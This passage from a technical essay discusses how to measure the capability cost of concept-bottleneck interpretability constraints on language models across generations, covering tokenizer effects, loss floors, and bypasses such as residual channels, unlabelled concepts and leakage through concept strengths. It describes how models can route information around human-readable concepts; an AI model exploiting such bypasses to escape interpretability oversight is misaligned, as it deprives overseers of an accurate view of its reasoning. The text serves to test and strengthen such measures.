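A loss gap converts in the same way. If a constrained model's loss is 0.10 nats per token higher than its baseline's and tokens average 4.0 bytes, the gap is 0.036 bits per byte. If the next generation has the same gap per token but its tokens average 4.8 bytes, the gap is 0.030 bits per byte and appears to have fallen by 17 percent. If the gap had instead stayed at 0.036 bits per byte, it would appear to have risen by 20 percent per token.

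The effect on the losses themselves is much larger. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained models with several tokenizers and listed the best losses at eight levels of compute. The tokenizers included byte-pair encoding (BPE), the standard method, which builds its token list by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, and SuperBPE, which also allows tokens that span several words. The table shows the best result for four of the tokenizers at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The last column applies the formula above and is approximate, because the researchers measured bytes per token on different text from the text they used for testing.

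| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 1.052 | 0.74 |
| BPE with 90% of its list disabled | 3.71 | 0.955 | 2.46 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 0.946 | 3.00 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.953 | 4.07 |

The character model has by far the lowest loss per token, yet it predicts the text worst.

Commercial developers also change tokenizers between versions. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had an updated tokenizer, which could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 from the same input, depending on the type of content. According to Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, this seems to have been the first such change in the Claude family. At the upper end of that range, the average token is 26 percent shorter, so if the two models predicted a text equally well, the newer one's loss per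 token would be 26 percent lower. Because the ratio varies with the content, researchers should measure T on the test text instead of using a published average.

Discarded bytes and unequal context can also distort the result. The formula assumes that the tokenizer preserves every byte, but the T5 token list, one of those tried in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, discards whitespace, so the model never has to predict some of the bytes in the denominator. If models get the same number of tokens of context, one with longer tokens has more text to predict from. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context.

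### What the tokenizer still affects

Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though researchers often describe it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* with an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability. Its loss is log₂ V bits per token, so its score in bits per byte is log₂ V divided by the average number of bytes per token. A larger vocabulary raises both quantities, but not in proportion. With BPE on English web text, the score is best at about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one BPE and one SuperBPE, differ by 0.88 bits per byte under this untrained model. Tokenizers learn to give common strings their own tokens, so even a uniform guess favours common text.

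Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that, in general, no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third.

This defect is tolerable when measuring the cost of a constraint. If the constrained model and its baseline use the same tokenizer, they have the same head start, which cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. Most of the head start also disappears with training. In the experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, BPE and SuperBPE models with equal compute never differed by more than about 0.01 bits per byte. But a gap of 0.01 could still matter when the cost being measured is only 0.03, so the constrained model and its baseline should share a tokenizer.

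*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* instead corrects the loss by subtracting that of a model that predicts tokens only from how often each occurs. The evidence for this measure was a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced that correlation to the mixture of model sizes in the data, since larger models do better on both measures. Once they removed the effect of size, the correlation was 0.057. The corrected loss is also an average per token, so it has the original problem with longer tokens. Bits per byte is the better choice for measuring a trend.

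Tokenizers will probably keep changing, because the best one may depend on compute. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* argues that larger models should have longer token lists. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a slight tendency in the other direction. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the full BPE token list gave the best result, but at 2 × 10²¹ the version with 90 percent of its list disabled did slightly better, at 0.8466 bits per byte against 0.8479. They put little weight on that difference and base their claim on a trend fitted to all the runs.

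When the tokenizer changes between generations, researchers can estimate the effect by training a small constrained model and a small baseline with the old tokenizer, then training both again with the new one. If the gap in bits per byte between the constrained model and the baseline is about the same with both tokenizers, the tokenizer is unlikely to explain much of a trend between the full-size generations.

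### How a tokenizer changes the constraint

Bits per byte corrects the loss measurement for a change of tokenizer, but the new tokenizer can also make the constraint itself tighter or looser. In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the concept layer may use at most 16 labelled concepts for each token during the main phase of training. If tokens average 4.0 bytes, a page of 4,000 bytes has 1,000 tokens, and the model can use labelled concepts up to 16,000 times on that page. If they average 4.8 bytes, the same page has 833 tokens and the limit falls to about 13,300, which is 17 percent lower.

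A change like the one in Claude Opus 4.7 would have the opposite effect. If the same text produced 35 percent more tokens, a limit per token would allow 35 percent more concepts for that text. The model would also do more computation on each page, since it runs once for every token. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that this extra computation is why shorter tokens help in their largest runs. If developers cap the length of written reasoning in tokens, the amount of text it allows can also change, because 1,000 tokens may hold 4,000 bytes of explanation in one generation and 3,000 in the next.

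Researchers could instead fix the number of concepts per byte and let the limit per token vary with the tokenizer. The original limit of 16 concepts per token, at 4.0 bytes per token, would become about 19 at 4.8 bytes per token. This removes the most obvious source of drift, though the two limits aren't perfectly equivalent because concepts may describe a whole sentence as well as a single token.

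Concept limits can also change during a training run. In the final phase, Guide Labs raises the limit on labelled concepts from 16 to 32 and restricts unlabelled concepts to 128 per token. A report should therefore give the limits in force when the researchers measured the loss.

### Choosing and keeping a test text

Even with one tokenizer and one unit, the result depends on the text. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models on different languages, with the same compute for each. The best English models reached 0.960 bits per byte, the best Russian models 0.461 and the best Hindi models 0.337. Most of this difference arises because a Russian sentence takes about twice as many bytes to store as its English translation, and a Hindi sentence about 2.6 times as many. When they doubled the length of English text by padding it with dummy bytes, the score fell from 0.960 to 0.492, although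 the text contained the same information. Extra bytes would shrink a loss gap in much the same way, so adding more Hindi to a test file could make a constraint's average effect on loss look smaller.

Changes in the mix of subjects in the test text can be just as misleading. Suppose a constraint raises loss by 0.01 bits per byte on ordinary prose and 0.03 on computer code, in both generations. If code makes up 10 percent of the first test file, the average increase is 0.012. If it makes up 40 percent of the second, the average is 0.018, and the constraint's effect seems to have grown by half. Developers often test models on held-out training data, so the test text changes whenever the training mixture does. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B first on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion from a mixture with more code and mathematics. Losses on test text from the two mixtures would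 not be comparable. Reporting separate results for prose, code and mathematics solves most of this problem and lets readers calculate an average with whatever weights they choose.

Contamination means that the test text, or something very similar, was in the training data. If the baseline and constrained models have both seen the text and learned it equally well, the gap between their losses may hardly change. But a concept layer could make word-for-word recall harder, since concepts like "legal" and "apology" don't determine the exact wording of a letter. The baseline would then gain more from contamination, and the measured capability cost would include a penalty for failing to memorise the test. That penalty could grow across generations as larger models memorise more. This is a conjecture, but researchers can test it with little compute by measuring the gap on two sets of similar documents,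 one that was in the training data and one that wasn't.

The safest test text is written after the training data of every model in the comparison has been collected. It should also stay fixed, but a fixed text that anyone can download will eventually end up in someone's training data. One solution is to write a large collection at the start, keep it private, and use a new part of it for each generation while holding the mix of subjects constant. This works best if people write the text for the purpose, since much recent web text may come from language models, which probably predict one another's writing more easily.

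Researchers can also keep the first generation's constrained model and baseline and test them on the same new text as the second generation's pair, so they don't need to reuse old loss figures. The new text will mention events and names that weren't in the older models' training data. This raises the loss of both older models, but the increase mostly cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

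### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Calculating a loss requires the probability the model gave to each correct token. Developers of closed models often provide only the generated text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, in which case outside researchers can't calculate bits per byte.

Asking the model to continue the same passage many times does not reliably estimate the probabilities of the least likely tokens, which each add the most to the loss. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats to the total loss, about as much as 13 tokens to which the model gives a probability of one half. That token would most likely never appear in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers would have no finite estimate of its loss.

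The best alternative is to have the developer, or an evaluator with access, run the test file and return the total loss, the number of tokens and the number of bytes for each document. These figures reveal very little about the model. However, the researchers have to send the test text to the company, so they should not rely on those documents to test the next generation.

If that isn't possible, researchers can still use repeated sampling for questions with a small set of possible answers. They ask each question many times, with the same sampling settings for both models, and calculate a loss from how often each model chooses each option. This gives a loss on decisions, which differs from the loss on text. Schaeffer and Koyejo make this distinction exact for multiple-choice tests. They split the loss on a correct answer into the loss from producing any of the listed options, the loss from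 picking the correct one, and the loss from the particular wording, and accuracy depends only on the second of these.

In 49 trained models that differed in their tokenizers, the first cost accounted for more of the difference in loss than the second in all sixteen test conditions. A separate study compared models that used 85 different tokenizers but were otherwise trained similarly. The correlation between bits per byte and test score was −0.30 on school mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar test. A strong relationship would have given a correlation close to −1. These studies varied the tokenizer, and a concept constraint might behave differently, but they are a good reason not to estimate a closed model's loss from its test scores. Its results belong in a separate series, in logits, as the earlier discussion of accuracy gaps recommends.

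### How researchers estimate a loss floor

Researchers can't measure the loss floor directly, because that would require training a model of unlimited size on unlimited data. Instead, they infer it from how quickly the losses of actual models level off. They train dozens or hundreds of models, record the size, training tokens and loss of each, and fit the scaling law's constants (the floor, two coefficients and two exponents) to those results. They usually measure the error of the fit with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs have less influence. The search for the best fit can get stuck on a poor answer, so they start it from many different guesses and keep the best result.

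The floor is hard to pin down because a change in the floor can be offset by a change in the exponent. The previous section used an invented baseline with the curve L = 1.8 + C^−0.15. Over a thousandfold range of compute, its loss falls from 2.800 to 2.155 nats. Two other curves start and end at the same losses:

- L = 1.7 + 1.1 × C^−0.128
- L = 1.9 + 0.9 × C^−0.183

Within that range, neither differs from the original by more than 0.02 nats, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. The floors are 0.2 nats apart, but only much larger runs would show which is right.

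The best-known case is DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, the source of the Chinchilla rule, which estimated a loss floor of 1.69 nats. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the study's data points from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03, and a data exponent of 0.366 instead of 0.285.

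The original researchers confirmed that the main cause was averaging the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which stopped the search before it reached the best fit. The early stop also explained the study's implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, while the study had more than 400. In a later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a figure and got an interval about 0.045 wide. The practical advice to increase model size and data together held in both re-analyses, but the loss floor had moved by 0.12 nats with no change in the models or the data.

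Better methods of fitting curves reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one returned by the standard method. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But on an artificial data set, two curves that were provably within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

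Even a large, careful study leaves the loss floor uncertain. From 320 models with ordinary tokenizers, Limisiewicz and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.680 bits per byte, with a 95 percent interval from 0.618 to 0.741. Their best model reached 0.847, so its reducible loss was between about 0.11 and 0.23 bits per byte, a twofold range. This uncertainty matters more as models approach the floor, because the reducible loss shrinks while the uncertainty about the floor need not. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute the floor dominates the loss completely, and scaling laws are then no use for deciding how to train. All these estimates also depend on the formula being right.

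### Four floors for the same models

Guide Labs' results add another difficulty, which is specific to diffusion language models such as Steerling-8B. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. Such a model doesn't give a text a single probability that researchers can read off. They have to hide tokens at various rates, measure how well the model restores them, and average the results. Madsen and colleagues did this in four ways, using the same unconstrained models each time, and fitted a floor to each set of losses:

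| Tokens hidden during measurement | Fitted floor (nats) | 90% interval | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tokens every time | 1.914 | 1.263 to 2.070 | −0.071 |
| Nine fixed shares, from 10% to 90% | 2.416 | 1.786 to 2.560 | −0.054 |
| One random share for each batch | 2.658 | 1.950 to 2.839 | −0.053 |
| A random share for each block of 64 tokens | 3.353 | 2.685 to 3.526 | −0.039 |

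The floor ranges from about 1.9 to 3.4 nats for identical models. Guide Labs uses the third method for its main results. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers can't compare floors between studies that use different methods, but that comparisons within their own study remain valid because the constrained and unconstrained models had the same treatment. The second conclusion seems right for the ranking of the models.

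They also describe the exponents as robust to the choice of method. The exponent for the best model size is, staying between 0.61 and 0.63, but the loss exponent falls by nearly half between the first row and the last. When they hid 10 percent of the tokens every time, the loss exponent was −0.120, and when they hid 90 percent it was −0.013, because a model that sees so little of the text improves very little with training. Calculating a cost multiplier from a fitted curve requires both the floor and the exponent, so two laboratories that measure loss differently could get different multipliers from equally good models. A constrained diffusion model also shouldn't have an ordinary next-token model as its baseline, because their losses are different quantities.

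### Matching losses on a measured curve

The table below shows the sensitivity for the invented example. In the second generation, the baseline had a loss of 2.155 nats and the constrained model 2.205. The first row puts three different floors into the multiplier formula and holds the exponent at 0.15. A real refit would also change the exponent, so the second row uses the three curves that agree to within 0.02 nats over the measured range. The third row extends those curves to a later generation with another thousand times as much compute and keeps the gap at 0.05 nats.

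| Assumed floor (nats) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, exponent held at 0.15 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Multiplier, exponent refitted | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Multiplier after extrapolation | 6.3 | 9.3 | 18 |

Because all three curves have to pass close to the same data, refitting the exponent removes most of the disagreement within the measured range, but it can't do so beyond that range. Combining a floor from one study with an exponent from another gives the larger error in the first row, even without extrapolating.

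The better method compares compute at equal loss, which doesn't require a loss floor. Researchers train unconstrained baselines at several levels of compute and choose the two with losses just above and just below the constrained model's. They interpolate between those two, on a log scale of compute, to estimate how much compute an unconstrained model needs to reach the same loss. Dividing the constrained model's compute by that estimate gives the multiplier.

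The results that Limisiewicz and colleagues published are detailed enough to try this. They involve no concept constraint, but SuperBPE can stand in for the constrained model and BPE for the baseline. With 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, SuperBPE reached 0.8582 bits per byte. BPE reached 0.8659 with 1 × 10²¹ and 0.8479 with 2 × 10²¹. Interpolation puts the matching BPE model at about 1.34 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the multiplier is 1.49. The same calculation at other levels of compute gives:

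| Compute (FLOPs) | BPE, bits per byte | SuperBPE, bits per byte | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0214 | 1.0273 | 1.10 |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.9461 | 0.9532 | 1.17 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.8891 | 0.8976 | 1.30 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8479 | 0.8582 | 1.49 |

If a laboratory had built its constrained model with SuperBPE and compared it with a BPE baseline, it would have found an apparent drop in capability that grew steadily with compute, even if the concept constraint had no effect on capability.

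Another advantage of interpolation is that adding a constant to every loss, or scaling every loss by the same factor, does not change the matching point. If the two models share a tokenizer and a test text, the multiplier is therefore the same in nats per token and in bits per byte. The choice between Guide Labs' four ways of measuring loss would matter only to the extent that it changes which baseline performs as well as the constrained model.

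The method needs baselines with losses on both sides of the constrained model's loss. The best losses that Limisiewicz and colleagues list for these tokenizers start at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. BPE already had a lower loss than SuperBPE at that level, so interpolating between the listed results can't give the multiplier there. For a constrained model trained with compute C, baselines at C/2, C/4 and C/8 would together take less compute than the constrained model itself and would cover any multiplier from 2 to 8. Adding a baseline at C would extend the range down to 1 but more than double the total baseline compute. Where nobody has trained large enough baselines, researchers should report the multiplier at the largest scale where the curve has measured points on both sides. If they extrapolate, they should give the range of answers from all the curves that fit about equally well.

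## Checking that the constraint binds

A cost multiplier of 1.02 may mean that constraining a model to human concepts barely reduces its capability, or that most of the information reaches the output without passing through those concepts. In the second case, the constraint doesn't bind, and the multiplier is low because the model is barely constrained. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

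The problem is worse when measuring a trend across generations. If more information bypasses the concepts as models grow, the constrained model gets closer to its baseline with each generation, so the capability cost appears to fall even though the model relies less and less on concepts that people understand. Four bypasses are common: a residual channel, unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself, extra information carried in the concepts' strengths, and a concept list so long that any list of that length would work as well.

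### The residual channel

Designers add a residual channel because a list of human concepts usually misses something the task needs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) notes that concept lists written by language models may not predict the answer well enough, so several methods add uninterpretable components to recover accuracy.

A residual channel does not harm the measurement if the designers remove it before testing. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) train text classifiers with a residual channel, add concepts until the channel's share of the decision stops falling, and then delete the channel. On news articles, two versions of their method scored 90.6 and 91.1 percent, against 91.0 for the unconstrained model. On medical abstracts, which are harder to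 classify, they scored 57.5 and 59.2 percent, against 62.7.

Steerling-8B keeps its residual channel. Madsen and colleagues split the network's final hidden state h into three parts, which they add together again before the output layer:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k̂ is the weighted sum of the labelled concepts, û is the weighted sum of the unlabelled ones, and ε is the residual. Substituting the definition of ε gives h̄ = h, so the output layer receives the same state as it would without the concept layer.

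The split still helps explain the model's outputs, because the output layer is linear and the score of every candidate token therefore divides exactly into a labelled, an unlabelled and a residual contribution. But the split doesn't withhold any information from the finished model, so the concept layer can reduce capability only through its effect on training. Training includes extra objectives for the concepts, and it randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 30 percent in the main phase, to reduce the model's reliance on it. Guide Labs' comparison of models with and without the layer thus measures how much capability is lost by training a network so that people can read part of its state. Restricting the model to human concepts could reduce capability much more.

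In an experiment by Madsen and colleagues, removing the residual from a model with about 1 billion parameters lowered its HellaSwag score from 0.36 to 0.31. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. The model size is approximate because the paper's text and table give different sizes for the ablation run. Madsen and colleagues say they don't know how this loss would compound at scale. One result from a small model scoring close to the guessing level can't support a trend, but it suggests that the residual carries information the model needs.

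### Unlabelled concepts

Removing the residual would still leave the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one in the Guide Labs models. Training pushes û towards what remains of h after subtracting the correct labelled concepts. If û reached that target and the model also predicted the labels perfectly, the labelled and unlabelled concepts would add up to h, leaving no residual. The model could then still use everything in its hidden state, even though every prediction passed through "concepts".

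In the scaling runs, Madsen and colleagues build all the unlabelled concept vectors from the same 256 basic directions, so û can vary in at most 256 directions, however many unlabelled concepts there are. That is 80 percent of the directions in the smallest network's hidden state, which has 320 numbers, but less than 7 percent in the largest configuration they list, which has 3,840. If this setting stays fixed as models grow, the path through û narrows relative to the network, and more of what the labelled concepts miss may have to go through the residual. If designers instead increased the number of directions faster than the width of the network, the path would widen relative to the network, and the measured cost could fall for that reason alone.

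The company's own measure of how much the concepts do is called Concept Contribution. For a predicted token y, with W_y standing for the output layer's weights for that token, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.876, while the fit to smaller models had forecast 0.915. The residual's share was therefore 12.4 percent instead of 8.5. Among the smaller models the score rose with compute, which is the basis for the claim in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that more of the prediction passes through the concept module as compute increases.

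That claim may be true but is weak evidence about human concepts, because the numerator includes the unlabelled concepts. A model would score 0.876 if its labelled concepts contributed 80 percent and its unlabelled ones 7.6 percent, or if those figures were swapped. The score could rise with scale while the labelled share shrinks.

The absolute values can also mislead. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. Concept Contribution is then 10/11, or 0.91, even though the labelled and unlabelled concepts cancel and the net score comes entirely from the residual. A separate figure for the labelled concepts would solve the first problem, but to solve this one, researchers have to remove the unlabelled concepts and the residual and see how well the model still predicts.

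### Leakage through concept strengths

Even a model with only labelled concepts can have a bypass. The strength of a concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry information beyond the concept's stated meaning.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and a model using the true concept labels could only guess. They trained the concept detector first, without reference to the task. A second network still classified 69 percent of digits correctly from the detector's outputs. The detector's score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the detector's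 boundary between fours and other digits, so the score contains a good deal of information about the digit's shape.

Leakage can also supply a missing concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent yes-or-no concepts and asked whether at least two were true, but gave the bottleneck only two of them. If those two agree, the answer is certain, and if they disagree, a guess is right half the time. The true labels for the two concepts therefore allow at most 75 percent accuracy. The bottleneck model trained on concepts and task together got more than 90 percent when the training put a low weight on concept accuracy.

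They then added an unlabelled unit to carry the missing concept. The unit didn't reliably capture it, and the two labelled units still contained information about it. An unlabelled channel in designs like Steerling-8B therefore doesn't guarantee that the labelled concepts will be free of other information.

The measured cost can depend heavily on how much a design leaks. On an artificial task with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues got 99.3 percent accuracy without a bottleneck. With a bottleneck whose concept strengths could take any value, they got 95.9 percent, a cost of 3.4 points. When they limited the strengths to between 0 and 1, with the same concepts and data, they got 89.5 percent, a cost of 9.8 points. A model that used the true concept labels got 74.5 percent, a cost of 24.8 points. A developer who changed only this limit between generations could make the cost appear to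 nearly triple, or to fall by about two thirds.

Leakage is probably also part of the reason the film-review classifier described earlier lost so little accuracy. Each of its concepts came from a list for either favourable or unfavourable reviews, and Sun and colleagues' correction step set a concept's score to zero whenever the review belonged to the other class. If an unfavourable review praised the acting, the target for "great acting" became zero. The concept units therefore learned partly to detect whether the review was favourable. On a set of Yelp reviews, the same step raised accuracy from 93.12 to 98.06 percent, above the unconstrained model's 97.78.

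The units have some meaning, since human raters in that study scored the explanations about 1.5 times as high as those from earlier methods. But one of the two rating tasks showed people only the texts that activated a unit most strongly. If those texts were favourable reviews that praised the acting, raters could not tell whether the unit detected acting, a favourable verdict or both.

In the Guide Labs models, training counters leakage by sometimes replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. The probability of replacement starts at 1, drops to one half early in training and reaches zero by the end of the final phase. The labels apply to whole passages, typically about 150 tokens long, and the concept objective only requires the model to detect the concept somewhere in the passage. This leaves the model largely free to vary where in a labelled passage the concept is active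 and how strongly. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a topic matters more for some words than for others, but it can also carry unrelated information.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage directly, by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals, and likewise for pairs of concepts. But a low score doesn't guarantee that the constraint binds. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four image models. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. It leaked almost nothing because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

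### When any set of concepts would do

The usual remedy for leakage is to round every strength to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with unrounded strengths and fell to about 50 percent with rounded ones, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* says that rounded concepts learned independently of the task cannot, by definition, leak.

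That is correct for a single concept, whose rounded value is only a yes or no, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still describe the input in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with random concepts, each of which splits the space of images along an arbitrary plane and has no meaning to a person. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. With rounded values, accuracy was 73.3 percent for 10 random concepts and 78.3 percent for 100. Without rounding, it was 82.7 and 92.4 percent. A network working from the pixels reached 99 percent.

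Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain why this happens in the common design where each concept's strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. Let d be the number of values in the state and k the number of concepts, with weights drawn at random. They compare the best classifier built on those concepts with any linear classifier built directly on the state, and prove that the expected squared error E between the two satisfies

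E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E = 0 if k ≥ d

where w holds the weights of the direct classifier and λ_max is the largest variance of the state in any direction. Once there are as many random concepts as numbers in the state, their strengths form a set of equations that can be solved for the whole state, and nothing is lost.

This can produce a false trend. Suppose one generation has 1,000 concepts and a state of 2,000 numbers, and the next has 4,000 of each. In the second generation, even meaningless concepts would let the model do everything the baseline does, so the capability cost could fall to zero even if the concepts were no better.

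To remedy this, Srivastava and colleagues fix the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight in the decision for each class. The table shows accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5 for random concepts, an earlier method called LF-CBM, and their own VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check that the concepts are visible in the training images. CLIP and ResNet are the underlying image networks.

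| Test and network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Bird species, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

The limit generally separates meaningful concepts from random ones, but the last row is an exception. Random concepts scored 68.91 percent there, well above LF-CBM and only 7 points below VLG-CBM, perhaps because that network's state already separated the bird species well. An NEC of 5 therefore does not prove that a constraint binds, and researchers should run the random control every time.

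Fixing the NEC also doesn't eliminate leakage through the remaining concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one set of images but had a leakage score of 92 percent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

Researchers should apply the limit while training the final layer instead of only displaying the five largest weights. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights for each bird species, 49 percent of LF-CBM's decisions changed, and two other methods changed 81 and 98 percent of theirs. Only 0.12 percent of VLG-CBM's decisions changed, because they had trained it with an NEC of 5. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses a generalised version of NEC, the Number of Contributing Concepts, for the same purpose.

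Neither the theorem nor the NEC carries over directly to a model that writes text. In Steerling-8B the "classes" are about 100,000 tokens, and each concept vector probably affects the score of nearly all of them, so the NEC would be close to the total number of concepts. The nearest equivalent is a limit on how many concepts can be active for one token, which is 32 labelled concepts in Guide Labs' final training phase. This limit is much looser than an NEC of 32 because the model can choose a different 32 for each token. Choosing 32 concepts from more than 33,000 can convey about 364 bits, even if each concept is only on or off, while about 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary. Limiting the number of active concepts therefore can't make the constraint bind unless the concepts also keep their stated meanings.

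### A test procedure

The following tests check for all four bypasses. They need access to the model's internal state, and some of them need further training.

1. Remove the residual, then the unlabelled concepts as well, and then round the strengths of the labelled concepts to on or off. After each step, measure the loss on the fixed test text and find the cost multiplier from the baseline curve. Do this once with the model as it stands and once after a short period of further training with those paths closed. The first result may exaggerate the cost because the model never had to work in that condition, and the second may understate it because the model can learn new ways to leak.
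2. Check how much the labelled concepts predict alone. If they do little better than a model that only knows how common each token is, the low cost of the complete system says almost nothing about human concepts.
3. Train a matching bottleneck with random labels. Shuffling the real labels among passages is a poor control, because no network could learn to predict them and the concepts would carry almost no information. A better method is to pick random directions in the internal state of a separate, fixed network and label a passage "yes" when it lies far enough along a direction. The cutoffs should make each random concept as common as the real concept it replaces. If the random bottleneck performs as well as the real one, the low cost doesn't depend on the concepts' meanings.
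4. Include a task that the concepts can't help with. For example, put an arbitrary four-digit number in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the list contains no concepts for particular digits or numbers, a model restricted to labelled concepts should succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. A much higher score reveals a bypass.
5. Report the cost at every level of strictness, since a single figure depends on which paths were open.

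The last step matters most for a trend. Here is an invented example with cost multipliers for two generations:

| Paths left open | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Labelled and unlabelled concepts | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Labelled concepts only | 4 | 7 |
| Labelled concepts only, on or off | 9 | 16 |

Without the residual, the cost rises from the first generation to the second, so the second generation must depend more on the bypasses. The cost falls only in the first row, so reporting that row alone would be misleading.

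Published results show a similar effect when researchers vary the number of concepts. On ImageNet with the CLIP network, LF-CBM was 6.86 points behind VLG-CBM at an NEC limit of 5, but only 0.46 points behind on average over six limits from 5 to 30. An average over many limits can therefore hide a large loss in performance at the strictest ones.

### What to hold equal across generations

A fair comparison between generations needs the same settings on both sides:

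- The open paths. Researchers should measure both generations with the residual removed, and again with the unlabelled concepts removed. They should also use the same rate of residual dropout in training, because a model that has practised without its residual will lose less when it disappears.
- The number of active concepts, counted per class for a classifier and per byte for a model that writes text, together with the precision of their strengths. A concept with 256 possible strengths can carry eight times as many bits as one that is on or off.
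- The pressure on concepts to keep their meanings. This includes the weight of the concept objective, how often training substitutes the correct labels, and the length of the passages that the labels cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that weaker supervision of the concepts led to more leakage.

As networks grow, the number of directions available to the unlabelled concepts and the share of the hidden state those directions take up can't both stay constant. If the number stays at 256, the share shrinks. The same is true of the length of the concept list and its ratio to the width of the state. Researchers should report results with the counts fixed and with the proportions fixed, and repeat the random control in each generation. Where a new design changes one of the other settings, they can train small models with both the old and new settings, as with a change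 of tokenizer.

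## Keeping the concept vocabulary comparable

The concept vocabulary is part of the constraint, so researchers loosen the constraint if they give a new model a longer or better-chosen list of concepts than they gave the old one. The capability cost can then fall even if the new model relies more on ideas that people lack. But a fixed list goes out of date, and it burdens a small model more than a large one. Whether to change the list depends on what the researchers want to know.

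### Three vocabulary policies

Researchers can use one fixed list of concepts for every generation. A rising capability cost then suggests that today's human concepts no longer suffice for newer models. Guide Labs does this and presents its library of more than 33,000 concepts as a common vocabulary that stays stable across model sizes and training runs.

A frozen list goes out of date, however. A list drawn up in 2026 has no entry for a programming language that appears in 2028, so the measured capability cost on text from 2029 may rise for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this by also measuring the cost on text from before the list's date. If the cost rises only on the new text, the list is probably out of date. If it rises on both, the newer model is more likely to be using ideas that the list never covered.

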